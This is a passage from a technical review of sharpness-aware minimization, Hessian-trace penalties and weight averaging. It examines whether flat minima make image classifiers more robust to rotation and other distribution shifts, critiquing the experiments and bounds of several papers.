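The average gain is 3.4 percentage points, and about two thirds of it comes from the colour-shift dataset. Without that dataset, the average is 1.6 points. Relative gains also make the rotation result look better than it is. The 0.84-point gain on rotated digits is twice as large in relative terms as the 1.34-point gain on Portraits, because Adam's accuracy on rotated digits is so low.

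Schapiro and Zhao also report that the strongest variants beat Adam by a relative 8.01% on average. The average gain is 5.4 percentage points. Both figures use the best variant for each dataset, FisherSAM for the two sets of digits and FriendlySAM for the other two, which could only be chosen after seeing the test results. Using FriendlySAM throughout would lower the relative figure only to 7.3%, but that choice also depends on the test results.

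### Three seeds and unequal tuning

Schapiro and Zhao ran three random seeds and don't define their ± figures. If these are standard deviations between runs, the gains on rotated digits are 0.84 points for SAM, with a standard error of about 1.2, and 1.97 points for FisherSAM, with a standard error of about 1.3. If they are already standard errors, the uncertainty is larger. Either way, neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The colour gain is about three standard errors if the figures are standard deviations, and less than two if they are standard errors.

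Three runs are few for this kind of comparison, because accuracy can differ by several percentage points between seeds. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained networks with Adam on PACS, the dataset of objects in different visual styles. Accuracy on the new style was 81.2%, 87.1% and 85.7% with three different seeds.

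The tuning was also unequal. For SAM, Schapiro and Zhao tried five values of the radius $\rho$, from 0.01 to 0.2, and reported the best accuracy. For FisherSAM, they also list four values of a second setting, which makes 20 combinations if they tried them all. They describe no such search for Adam. They also mention no separate validation set, so they seem to have chosen the settings by accuracy on the same test they report.

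Picking the best of several settings this way can produce an apparent gain even if none of them is really better than Adam. If an average over three runs varies by about 1.0 point, as Adam's spread suggests, the best of five independent averages would be about 1.2 points too high, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points. The reported gains are 0.84 for SAM and 1.97 for FisherSAM, so selection alone could plausibly account for both. This calculation is rough, because results from the same seeds at neighbouring settings aren't independent and SAM's own runs varied less than Adam's.

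Schapiro and Zhao report a learning rate of 0.01 for the Adam steps inside SAM and 0.001 for plain Adam, and call both the default in PyTorch, the software they used. PyTorch's default for Adam is 0.001. Either 0.01 is a misprint, or the SAM networks trained at ten times the baseline's learning rate. If they did, the experiment changed two things at once, and readers can't tell which one had the effect.

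A higher learning rate can improve robustness by itself. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that it made networks rely less on misleading cues, such as the colour of a digit when colour usually goes with the label in training. They didn't test rotation or a uniform change in brightness, so we can't tell from their results what a tenfold increase would do here. Still, all eight SAM methods beat Adam on colour by 8.7 to 11.6 points, even NoSAM, which perturbs only a small part of the network. We would expect a pattern like that if the learning rate shared by all eight caused much of the improvement.

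SAM had two further advantages. It used about twice as much computation as Adam for the same number of passes, and Adam may be easy to beat under distribution shift. After searching widely over the settings, Naganuma and colleagues found that Adam and a similar optimiser did worse than SGD-type methods on 10 of 12 tasks. On PACS, SAM beat Adam by 2.7 points but trailed SGD with momentum, a standard version of SGD, by 0.4 points.

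### The bound for changed data

Schapiro and Zhao also derive a bound on the loss under distribution shift that includes sharpness. Suppose one network has expected loss $E_{\text{up}}$ on upright digits and $E_{\text{rot}}$ on rotated ones. Let $S$ be SAM's measure of its sharpness on the upright digits. For this network, their lemma implies

$$E_{\text{rot}} \le E_{\text{up}} + 2S + C\,D .$$

Here $D$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of pictures, the smallest average change in pixels that turns one set into the other. $C$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change as the picture changes.

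An older result, which Schapiro and Zhao quote, already gives $E_{\text{rot}} \le E_{\text{up}} + C\,D$ for any network, flat or sharp. The sharpness term only loosens this bound, so a flatter network doesn't get a better guarantee from it. Flatness could still help if it lowered $C$, the sensitivity to pixels, but the proof treats $C$ as a fixed number. A 60-degree rotation also makes $D$ large, because it moves a pixel in the middle of an edge by half the picture's width.

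They acknowledge this weakness in the second part of their study, where they say the bound is asymptotically no better than the earlier one and doesn't explain SAM's gains. They also don't report sharpness measurements, so even a reliable gain would not show that flatness caused it.

### Adapting through intermediate angles

In the second part, the network also gets rotated digits to train on, but without labels. The method is called gradual self-training, and Schapiro and Zhao used it with the same network:

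1. Train on upright digits with their labels.
2. Let the network label digits that are turned slightly further than the last ones.
3. Train it on those digits, treating its own labels as correct.
4. Repeat until the digits are turned by 60 degrees.

For rotation they used 50 stages, so each one adds about 1.2 degrees.

| Method | Accuracy at 60° |
|---|---|
| Adam | 93.84 ± 1.64 |
| SAM | 94.54 ± 0.60 |
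| ASAM | 93.69 ± 0.51 |
| FisherSAM | 93.69 ± 2.37 |
| K-SAM | 85.12 ± 5.72 |
| LookSAM | 89.57 ± 2.28 |
| FriendlySAM | 94.81 ± 0.05 |
| ESAM | 93.23 ± 0.24 |
| NoSAM | 94.60 ± 0.83 |

With Adam, the intermediate angles raised accuracy from 25.3% to 93.8%, a gain of 68.6 points. Replacing Adam with SAM added 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the ± figures are standard deviations. Five of the eight SAM methods did worse than Adam. The order of the methods also changed, which is common when the differences are mostly noise. FisherSAM, the best without adaptation, fell slightly below Adam, and NoSAM, the worst without adaptation, moved above it.

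K-SAM's drop of 8.7 points may be real. It trains on the digits with the highest loss, and after a few stages many of those could be digits the network had mislabelled. Training hardest on these would then carry the mistakes into every later stage.

The best evidence for SAM is that accuracy on the rotated digits rose fairly steadily with $\rho$ and was highest at 0.2, the largest value tried. A steady rise is less likely to be luck than a good result at a single value. But the total rise is small, and Schapiro and Zhao took the number of stages from SAM's best result, which may put the other variants at a slight disadvantage. They describe Adam here as SAM with $\rho = 0$, which suggests that both used the same learning rate, though they don't say so.

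SAM's average relative gain with adaptation is 0.82% across the four datasets. When the best variant is chosen for each dataset, the average gain is 1.52% in the abstract but 1.42% in the text, and the published accuracies match the 1.42% figure.

If the same 50,000 digits appear at every angle, each stage shows the network slightly rotated copies of digits it has just trained on, so the 94% does not measure accuracy on unfamiliar digits. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), which first tested the method, showed each digit at only one angle and reported 87.9% accuracy at 55 to 60 degrees. That experiment also had fewer stages and less data per stage, so the repeated digits may explain only part of the gap.

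How a network adapts seems to matter more than whether it uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that moves the network's features continuously from one angle to the other. It beat the best earlier gradual method by 6.4 points on rotated digits. With a single intermediate angle, about 30 degrees worked best, and going straight from 0 to 60 worked worst. The thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that simply adding SAM to other adaptation methods did not improve accuracy on the new data.

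### Smaller angles and later studies

These results don't show whether SAM helps at 5 or 15 degrees. At 60 degrees without adaptation, networks trained with either method mislabel about three quarters of the digits, so an advantage at small angles could have disappeared. The standard digit network of Engstrom and colleagues still averaged 95.7% over random rotations of up to 30 degrees. A difference between SAM and Adam would be easiest to see somewhere between these extremes. Testing the trained networks every five degrees from 0 to 60 would take very little computation.

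A search found no later study of SAM that reports accuracy on rotated images separately. *Geometric Stability* (2026) compares the internal features of networks trained with and without SAM, and its design would suit a rotation test. It varies only $\rho$, including $\rho = 0$ for ordinary SGD, and trains 15 networks at each value. Given the spreads Schapiro and Zhao report, 15 runs per optimizer would cut the standard error of the difference between SAM and Adam on rotated digits from 1.2 points to about 0.5.

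## Penalising curvature directly

Training with a curvature penalty minimises, for example, $L(w) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Such penalties have raised accuracy on unaltered test images by up to almost six percentage points. But a brief search of arXiv papers found no study that tested classifiers trained this way on slightly cropped and rotated images. The nearest result was the rotated-digit experiment of Zou and colleagues, who measured sharpness after training but did not penalise it.

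### Estimating the trace without the Hessian

ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 120 trillion entries. Hutchinson's estimator finds the trace without computing them. It uses a random vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Multiplying out gives

$$v^\top H v = \sum_i H_{ii}\,v_i^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} H_{ij}\,v_i v_j .$$

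Every $v_i^2$ is 1, while $v_iv_j$ is $+1$ as often as $-1$, so it averages to zero. The average over many random vectors is therefore the trace.

In the two-weight network from the rescaling objection, every entry of the Hessian $H$ at $(1, 1)$ is 1, so the trace is 2. The vector $v = (1, 1)$ gives $v^\top H v = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$, and $v = (1, -1)$ gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$. The other two sign vectors give the same two values, so the average is 2, which equals the trace.

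For a real network, the computer gets $v^\top H v$ in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$, as in ordinary training.
2. Multiply each entry of $g$ by the matching entry of $v$ and add up the results, which gives the single number $g^\top v$.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the weights, which gives $Hv$, and multiply by $v$ again.

In the example with $v = (1, 1)$, step 2 gives $(w_1w_2 - 1)(w_1 + w_2)$. Its derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ at $(1, 1)$ are both 2, so $Hv = (2, 2)$ and $v^\top H v = 4$, as before. To lower the trace, training must differentiate this result once more, which makes the penalty slow.

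Other random vectors also work but can be much noisier. At $(10, 0.1)$, where the trace is 100.01, sign vectors give an estimate of either 98.01 or 102.01. If the entries of $v$ come from a normal distribution instead, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 141. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues, 2020) used normal vectors for an early penalty on each layer's Hessian trace. It found that the middle layers' eigenvalues were most like the whole network's, so it also tried penalising only those layers.

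As with SAM, a lower trace doesn't have to mean a more robust network. In the two-weight example, the trace is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ everywhere, so penalising it is the same as weight decay. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the best weights are about $(0.999, 0.999)$. Training from $(10, 0.1)$ to these weights cuts the trace from 100 to 2 but changes the network's output for any positive input by only 0.2%.

Batch normalisation leaves another loophole, because enlarging the weights before a normalised layer lowers the trace without changing the network's outputs. Weight decay discourages this.

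### A stochastic Hessian-trace penalty

Liu, Yu and Lin (2023), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the Hessian trace, which they estimated using Hutchinson's method. They tested a full penalty and a partial one that needs less computation. The partial penalty includes each layer with probability $p$ and uses only a few randomly chosen weights from each included layer. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, with standard errors over five runs.

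| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline with weight decay | 94.00 ± 0.24 |
| Label smoothing | 94.40 ± 0.07 |
| Mixup | 95.39 ± 0.13 |
| Partial penalty, $p = 0.01$, one random vector | 95.37 ± 0.09 |
| Partial penalty, $p = 0.01$, ten random vectors | 95.42 ± 0.11 |
| Partial penalty, $p = 0.05$, ten random vectors | 95.49 ± 0.06 |
| Full penalty, five random vectors | 95.59 ± 0.06 |

The version that needs the least compute gains 1.37 points over the baseline, about five standard errors, and takes only 1.2 times as long to train. Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from four values and mention no separate validation set, but picking the best of four can't produce a gain that large by chance. Mixup, which needs no second derivatives, does equally well.

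It is less clear that the gain comes from a lower trace. If the partial penalty works as described, about four random vectors in five include none of the network's roughly 20 layers when $p = 0.01$, and a vector covers at most one weight in 5,000 on average. Both versions used $\lambda = 0.001$, so the partial penalty was on average thousands of times weaker than the full one, yet it gained 1.37 points compared with the full penalty's 1.59. Either a tiny penalty is enough or something else helps, perhaps the noise the penalty adds to training. Liu and colleagues report no sharpness measurements that could settle this.

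They also compare their result with the 88.13% that Sankar and colleagues reported for the same design and dataset. But Sankar and colleagues' penalty improved on their baseline by only 0.10 points, so most of the seven-point gap must come from how the two groups trained their networks.

Liu and colleagues tested only on unaltered images, and they don't say whether they cropped the training images. The bound that motivated their penalty covers only linear models and ordinary new data, so it gives no guarantee for rotated images. They also tested a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input pixels, which might seem a more direct way to improve robustness. It scored only 89.23% on the unaltered images.

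### Noise in the weights

Random noise in the weights can also penalise the trace. Let $u$ be noise whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Near $w$,

$$L(w + u) \approx L(w) + g^\top u + \tfrac12\,u^\top H u .$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, the products of different entries cancel as they do in Hutchinson's estimator, and each squared entry averages $\sigma^2$. This leaves

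$$\mathbb{E}\,L(w+u) \approx L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H ,$$

so minimising the average loss under noise amounts to a trace penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2/2$. At $(10, 0.1)$ with $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula gives an average rise of 0.0050, which is correct to about one part in a million.

But a training step usually uses a single draw of noise, and then the slope term $g^\top u$ can outweigh the curvature term. At $(10, 0.11)$, slightly off the curve of minima, the slope term is typically about 0.01 in size, twice the curvature term. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, cancel the slope term by computing the gradient at both $w + u$ and $w - u$ and taking a step with the average. This requires two gradients per step, like SAM.

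Their first experiments fine-tuned ResNet-34 (continued training a network already trained on other images) on three datasets. Plain noise improved on SGD by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The paired version improved on SGD by 1.4 to 4.9 points. It also beat a version with two independent noise draws by 3.6% on average with the same compute, which suggests that the pairing itself helps.

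The larger comparison covered six datasets, with five runs of each method.

| Dataset | Hessian trace, SGD / SAM / paired noise | Accuracy, SGD / SAM / paired noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,128 / 2,429 / 1,728 | 96.1% / 97.0% / 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13,188 / 9,227 / 5,244 | 82.8% / 84.0% / 84.9% |
| Aircraft | 5,471 / 4,499 / 3,678 | 60.5% / 62.3% / 63.2% |
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 3,674 / 3,285 / 2,958 | 80.0% / 77.0% / 78.1% |
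| Indoor scenes | 3,629 / 3,159 / 2,737 | 76.7% / 77.2% / 78.2% |
| Retina scans | 28,607 / 15,444 / 10,970 | 62.2% / 65.0% / 67.0% |

Paired noise has the lowest trace on every dataset and beats SAM by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The largest gain, on retina scans, is five images in a test set of 250. On Caltech-256, SGD has the highest trace and the highest accuracy, unless its 80.0% is a misprint.

SAM's flattest setting wasn't always the most accurate either. When Zhang, Li and Ju raised its radius from 0.02 to 0.05 on one dataset, the trace fell from 3,159 to 3,028, but accuracy also fell, from 76.6% to 73.8%.

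Zhang, Li and Ju also combined paired noise with random flips and crops of the training images and, in a separate test, with a penalty on moving the weights far from their starting point. These additions lowered the trace by a further 13.6% and the test loss by 16.3%, but both figures are averages over the two, so the effect of the crops alone is unclear. Since they present crops as an addition, their main comparison probably didn't use them. All the test results they discuss are for unaltered images, so we don't know whether the noise adds any robustness to a network already trained on crops.

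### CR-SAM

Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *CR-SAM*, added a curvature penalty to SAM because they found that SAM's estimate of the worst nearby loss becomes less accurate during training. SAM makes this estimate by taking one uphill step. They divided the rise in loss after this step by the rise after a 20-step climb, averaged over 5,000 training examples. The ratio fell during training, with a large drop in the later stages, so SAM increasingly underestimates the worst nearby loss.

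The Hessian trace and top eigenvalue didn't reflect this, since both rose and then fell. The trace could also be 50 times larger on test images than on training images, so a network that is flat on its training images may be much sharper on new ones, even unrotated ones.

Wu and colleagues therefore divide the trace by the size of the gradient:

$$C(w) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H}{\|\nabla L(w)\|} .$$

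This normalised trace kept growing during training and had similar values on training and test images. Some of the growth is automatic because the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum. The rescaling objection also applies to this measure. For two versions of the two-weight network with the same small error, $C$ is about seven times larger near $(10, 0.1)$ than near $(1, 1)$, while the plain trace is fifty times larger.

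Directly minimising $C$ could backfire, because a network can lower it by making the gradient bigger. CR-SAM instead adds $\alpha \log \mathrm{tr}\,H + \beta \log \|\nabla L\|$ to SAM's loss, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. It estimates curvature from three values of the loss,

$$v^\top H v \approx \frac{L(w + \rho v) + L(w - \rho v) - 2L(w)}{\rho^2} ,$$

which avoids second derivatives. For a true trace estimate, $v$ would have to be random. Wu and colleagues use only the gradient's direction, where they expect high curvature, so CR-SAM really penalises curvature along one direction per step.

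The trace still fell a lot. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the trace was 32,674 with SGD, 14,177 with SAM and 7,968 with CR-SAM, and accuracy was 78.3%, 79.8% and 80.8% respectively. But Wu and colleagues measured these traces on the test images, so a network may have a lower trace only because it fits those images better.

Wu and colleagues trained all their CIFAR networks on randomly cropped and flipped images, and used stronger augmentation for some. Across four network designs and three kinds of augmentation, CR-SAM beat SAM by 0.3 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.8 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. The gains were about as large with AutoAugment, which also rotates and shears some training images, as with crops and flips alone. Augmentation therefore doesn't seem to replace CR-SAM's contribution to clean accuracy. The gains may be slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues chose the settings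 by test accuracy and CR-SAM has two more settings than SAM.

On CIFAR-100 with a 28-layer wide residual network, Liu and colleagues' partial trace penalty raised accuracy from 74.6% to 80.3%. Wu and colleagues got 81.8% with the same architecture using SGD with crops and flips but no curvature penalty, which makes the gain of almost six points much less impressive. The two groups used different batch sizes, so crops may not explain the whole difference between their results.

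Of the three methods, only CR-SAM has a reported test on changed images. Wu and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, using random crops, and tested them on ImageNet-C (photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage) and ImageNet-R (drawings, paintings and other renditions). The table shows CR-SAM's gain over SAM in percentage points.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
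|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| ViT-S/32 (image transformer) | 1.45 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/32 (larger image transformer) | 1.77 | 1.14 | 0.73 |

CR-SAM is more accurate than SAM on the changed images in every case, but usually by less than on the clean ones. The share of clean accuracy that the networks keep on ImageNet-C differs by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two methods. This looks like the clean-accuracy confound, in which a better classifier does better everywhere. By contrast, SAM's gain over ordinary training averaged 2.6 points on ImageNet-C and 1.4 on clean images. If flatness explained that extra robustness, one would expect CR-SAM to add more.

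A rotation test would take little compute, since Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues' results for standard networks on that dataset leave plenty of room for improvement. The experiment should compare networks trained with and without the penalty, both with and without rotated training images. If all the networks were trained on rotated images, a null result could mean that augmentation had already provided the robustness the penalty would have added.

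### SAM's single step

Taking more steps often doesn't help SAM, even though its single step estimates the worst case poorly. Chen and Zhou (2026) explain why in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. SAM computes a gradient at a nearby point with higher loss but applies it at the original weights, so the gradient's usefulness depends on whether it points from those weights towards the highest loss nearby.

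The loss $\tfrac12 w_1^2 + 5w_2^2$ curves ten times as strongly along $w_2$ as along $w_1$. At $(1, 0.1)$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$, which is equally large in both directions. After a climb to $(1.1, 0.2)$, the gradient is $(1.1, 2)$, which is larger along the sharper direction, $w_2$. Stepping against this second gradient therefore moves the weights away from high curvature more effectively than stepping against the first.

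Chen and Zhou prove that, when the loss is a bowl of this kind and the two gradients aren't parallel, the second gradient leads to a higher loss than the first at any large enough distance. They also show that some mixture of the two leads to an even higher loss, so SAM's direction is rarely the best. With several uphill steps, the path can curve, and the last gradient may then point towards high loss from the end of the path but towards a fairly flat region from the original weights. So a 20-step climb can find a higher loss than one step, as Wu and colleagues observed, and still give a worse update.

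XSAM measures the loss a fixed distance away in 20 to 40 directions once per pass through the data, and steers away from the one with the highest loss. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SAM reached 80.9%, 80.9% and 80.7% accuracy with one, two and four uphill steps, while XSAM reached 81.3%, 81.4% and 81.4%. On ImageNet, the gain for ResNet-50 was only 0.18 points.

XSAM optimises SAM's stated objective more accurately, so these small gains suggest that the crude approximation wasn't lowering SAM's clean accuracy much. The comparisons all use standard test sets, so they don't measure whether a better approximation would help more with rotated images.

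### Consistency penalties

Some methods show a network an image and an altered copy, and penalise any difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities. Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, connect such consistency penalties to curvature. If the probability of class $k$ moves from $p_k$ to $p_k + \epsilon_k$, a broad family of penalties reduces, for small changes, to

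$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_k \frac{\epsilon_k^2}{p_k} ,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the penalty. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice, $c$ is 1. When two probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.88 and 0.12, the formula gives 0.0022 and the exact value is 0.0020.

The same formula applies to changes in the weights. For a small weight change $\delta$, the penalty is about $\tfrac{c}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ describes how strongly the probabilities respond to the weights. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, $F$ equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, which accounts for the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. Training for consistent predictions under random weight noise is therefore close to penalising the Hessian trace.

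For a small change in the image, the formula has the same form, but its matrix describes sensitivity to the pixels. A one-pixel translation can change the pixel values too much for this approximation. The consistency penalty itself is not limited to small changes, so one could apply it directly to rotated copies without using flatness.

Jamoussi and Kountouris masked 2% of each image instead of using rotated copies, and fine-tuned EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network, on four datasets with nine seeds each. They varied a setting $\alpha$ that scales the penalty by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which rises from 0.09 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Accuracy was best at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the penalty is strongest. But changing $\alpha$ is much like changing $\lambda$, so this mainly shows that a stronger penalty was better within the range they tried.

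They also measured flatness for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in a two-dimensional slice of the weight space. The trace averaged 6.4 ± 3.6 without the penalty and 3.5 ± 2.7 with the strongest one. With three seeds, this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, making a network less sensitive to changes in the image also makes it flatter, whereas curvature penalties are meant to make a network more robust by flattening it. Flatness and robustness could then be correlated even if flattening a network did not make it more robust.

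### Training away from flat minima

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, reversed the penalty to push networks away from flat solutions. They used relative flatness, the measure from Petzka and colleagues that accounts for the size of the weights. The networks, including ResNets on CIFAR-10 and image transformers on ImageNet, took longer to become accurate on new data. The delay resembled grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later.

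This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, though a term that rewards sharpness might slow learning for other reasons. Han and colleagues partly address this concern. They also interfered with the tight clustering of same-class images in the later layers, and the networks without such clusters still did well on new data, so not every disruption of training causes a delay.

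These experiments concern new data of the same kind as the training data. Han and colleagues also keep Petzka and colleagues' condition that the training data represent the new data well. Upright images may not represent rotated ones well.

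## Weight averaging and SAM on other kinds of changed images

Weight averaging and SAM have done better on changed images than curvature penalties. SWAD, the dense form of weight averaging, raised accuracy on images with unfamiliar styles and locations by an average of 2.7 percentage points over ordinary training. SAM raised one network's accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged photographs by 15 points. But none of these tests isolates translation or rotation, and some of the gains seem to come from something other than flatness.

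### How SWAD averages weights

Cha, Chun and colleagues, in *SWAD* (2021), designed the method for small datasets, where ordinary SWA has two problems. SWA usually averages fewer than ten settings of the weights, which locates the middle of a flat region only roughly. A network already trained on ImageNet can also start to overfit a new set of 10,000 images within a few passes, and SWA then averages in weights that have become worse. SWAD averages the weights after every training step and uses the loss on held-back images to decide when to start and stop:

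1. Hold back a fifth of the training images and keep measuring the loss on them during training.
2. Start averaging at the first measurement that the next two don't improve on.
3. After every training step, add the current weights to the average.
4. End the average when six measurements in a row exceed 1.3 times the loss at the start (1.2 times for one dataset).

If the loss is 0.20 when averaging starts, for example, it ends once six measurements in a row are above 0.26.

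Cha and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss $L_T$ on a new kind of data:

$$L_T < \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma} \hat L(w+\Delta) + D + \text{sampling term}.$$

The first term is SAM's objective with radius $\gamma$, so it is lower at a flat minimum than at an equally good sharp one. $D$ measures how far apart the old and new data are. It is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of pictures. If every training picture is upright and every test picture is clearly rotated, the set of upright pictures has probability 1 in training and 0 in testing. $D$ is then 1, which is also the largest loss the theorem allows, so the bound gives no information about rotation.

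The sampling term is a problem even without a distribution shift, because it grows with the number of weights. With the 23 million weights of ResNet-50 and about 6,000 training images, the term is around 50 even when $\gamma$ is as large as half the width of the whole region of possible weights. The argument for SWAD therefore depends on its experiments.

### Accuracy on new styles and places

Cha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on five datasets, following the DomainBed procedure of leaving out one kind of picture (a domain) at a time. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the domains differ in style, for example photographs and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by cameras in different places.

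The table gives accuracy on the domains left out, averaged over three runs. The "best earlier" column shows the best published method for each dataset separately.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier | SWAD | SAM | SAM and SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| VLCS | 77.3% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| OfficeHome | 67.6% | 68.7% | 70.6% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
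| TerraIncognita | 47.8% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| DomainNet | 44.0% | 43.6% | 46.5% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| Average | 64.2% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 64.5% | 65.5% |

SWAD beats the best earlier result on every dataset, by 1.6 points on average. The paper's text gives a lead of 2.6 points on PACS, but its table gives 1.5. If anything, the 1.6-point average understates SWAD's lead over any single earlier method, since none was best on every dataset. CORAL had the highest average of the earlier methods, at 64.5%.

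Cha and colleagues also report that SWAD gains 3.6 points over ordinary training, but they took the figure for ordinary training from older published results. They trained on DomainNet for three times as long as the older study, and this alone raised the accuracy of ordinary training on it from 40.9% to 44.0%. SWAD's gain over their own runs of ordinary training is 2.7 points.

Better accuracy on familiar kinds of picture doesn't seem to explain this gain. In a separate test on PACS, Cha and colleagues measured accuracy both on new pictures from the training domains and on the domain left out. On the training domains, SWAD scored 97.7% and CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training picture into another, scored 97.6%. On the domain left out, SWAD scored 87.1% and CutMix scored 83.8%, which was lower than ordinary training scored.

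SWAD also helped on ImageNet. It raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on unaltered photographs, from 76.5% to 77.0%, but by 2.1 points on the drawings and other renditions of ImageNet-R and by 3.1 points on photographs with misleading backgrounds.

A network could do all of this without coping better with moved or rotated objects. A dog is usually upright in both photographs and sketches, and a network could classify the sketches better by relying less on colour and fur texture. Objects appear at different positions in these datasets, including in the training pictures. An experimenter could measure the effect of translation by moving the test pictures a few pixels and comparing SWAD with ordinary training on the same domain.

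### Flatness and variety in the average

Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's gain to flatness, which they measured as the average rise in loss after random weight changes of a fixed length. On PACS, the SWAD networks were the flattest in every comparison, and the SWA and SAM networks were also flatter on average than those trained the ordinary way.

But SAM's results don't fit this explanation well. On average, SAM scored only 0.3 points higher than ordinary training, and on TerraIncognita it scored 4.5 points lower. In the separate test on PACS, it gained 0.8 points on new pictures from the training domains but only a statistically insignificant 0.2 on the domain left out. Cha and colleagues report an average gain of 1.2 points for SAM across the five datasets and take this as support for flatness, but they again compare it with the older published results.

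In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and measured the top Hessian eigenvalue. It was 673 with ordinary training, 265 with SWA, 237 with SAM and 117 when they averaged the weights SAM visited. This combination was the flattest and also the most accurate on ordinary test images. But under distribution shift, adding SAM to SWAD lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Flatness can't explain that drop unless SAM with SWAD was sharper than SWAD alone on those datasets.

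Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM keeps the weights too similar during training, which leaves less variety for SWAD to average. If so, the variety matters in itself, as it does when several networks vote on a label. Kaddour and colleagues cite an argument that SWA may help regardless of the shape of the loss.

SAM's minima are also flatter than SWA's by those eigenvalues, whereas Cha and colleagues found the reverse on PACS. Both results could be right, because the top eigenvalue measures curvature in the sharpest direction, while Cha and colleagues measured flatness in random directions.

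When to average also matters a good deal. On PACS and VLCS together, a version of SWA with a constant learning rate scored 81.6%. Averaging after every step over the same fixed period scored 81.7%, and choosing the period by the loss on held-back data raised this to 83.0%. Most of SWAD's advantage over SWA on these two datasets therefore comes from leaving out weights from before the network has learned enough or after it has overfitted. Leaving them out may help because they are sharper, or simply because they are worse.

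*DGSAM* (2025) describes fake flat minima, which look flat only when the domains are combined. These could explain SAM's weak results even if flatness does improve robustness. The DGSAM method perturbs the weights gradually, one domain after another, to flatten the loss in each. It reportedly beats earlier methods on several benchmarks with less computation than SAM. This supports the hypothesis that flatness helps when it holds within each domain, although going through the domains in turn could also help for other reasons. Researchers could apply the same method to rotation by treating each range of angles as a domain. In contrast to DGSAM's reported gains, the 2025 thesis discussed earlier found no benefit from simply adding SAM to other adaptation methods.

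### SAM on networks without convolution

SAM's largest reported gains on changed images come from networks that don't use convolution. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pretraining or Strong Data Augmentations*, compared ResNets with two newer designs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and learns which patches to combine, while an MLP-Mixer combines the patches through fully connected layers. They trained all the networks from scratch on ImageNet, using only random cropping and mirroring to vary the training pictures.

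The table gives accuracy without and with SAM. In the model names, S and B stand for small and base, the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, and "x2" marks a ResNet with layers twice as wide.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C (damaged) | ImageNet-R (renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% / 79.3% | 50.0% / 52.2% | 25.3% / 25.7% |
| ResNet-101x2 | 78.5% / 80.9% | 49.3% / 54.0% | 24.6% / 27.8% |
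| ViT-S/32 | 68.4% / 70.5% | 43.3% / 46.2% | 19.0% / 21.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% / 79.9% | 46.6% / 56.5% | 20.1% / 26.4% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% / 77.4% | 33.8% / 48.8% | 14.5% / 24.7% |

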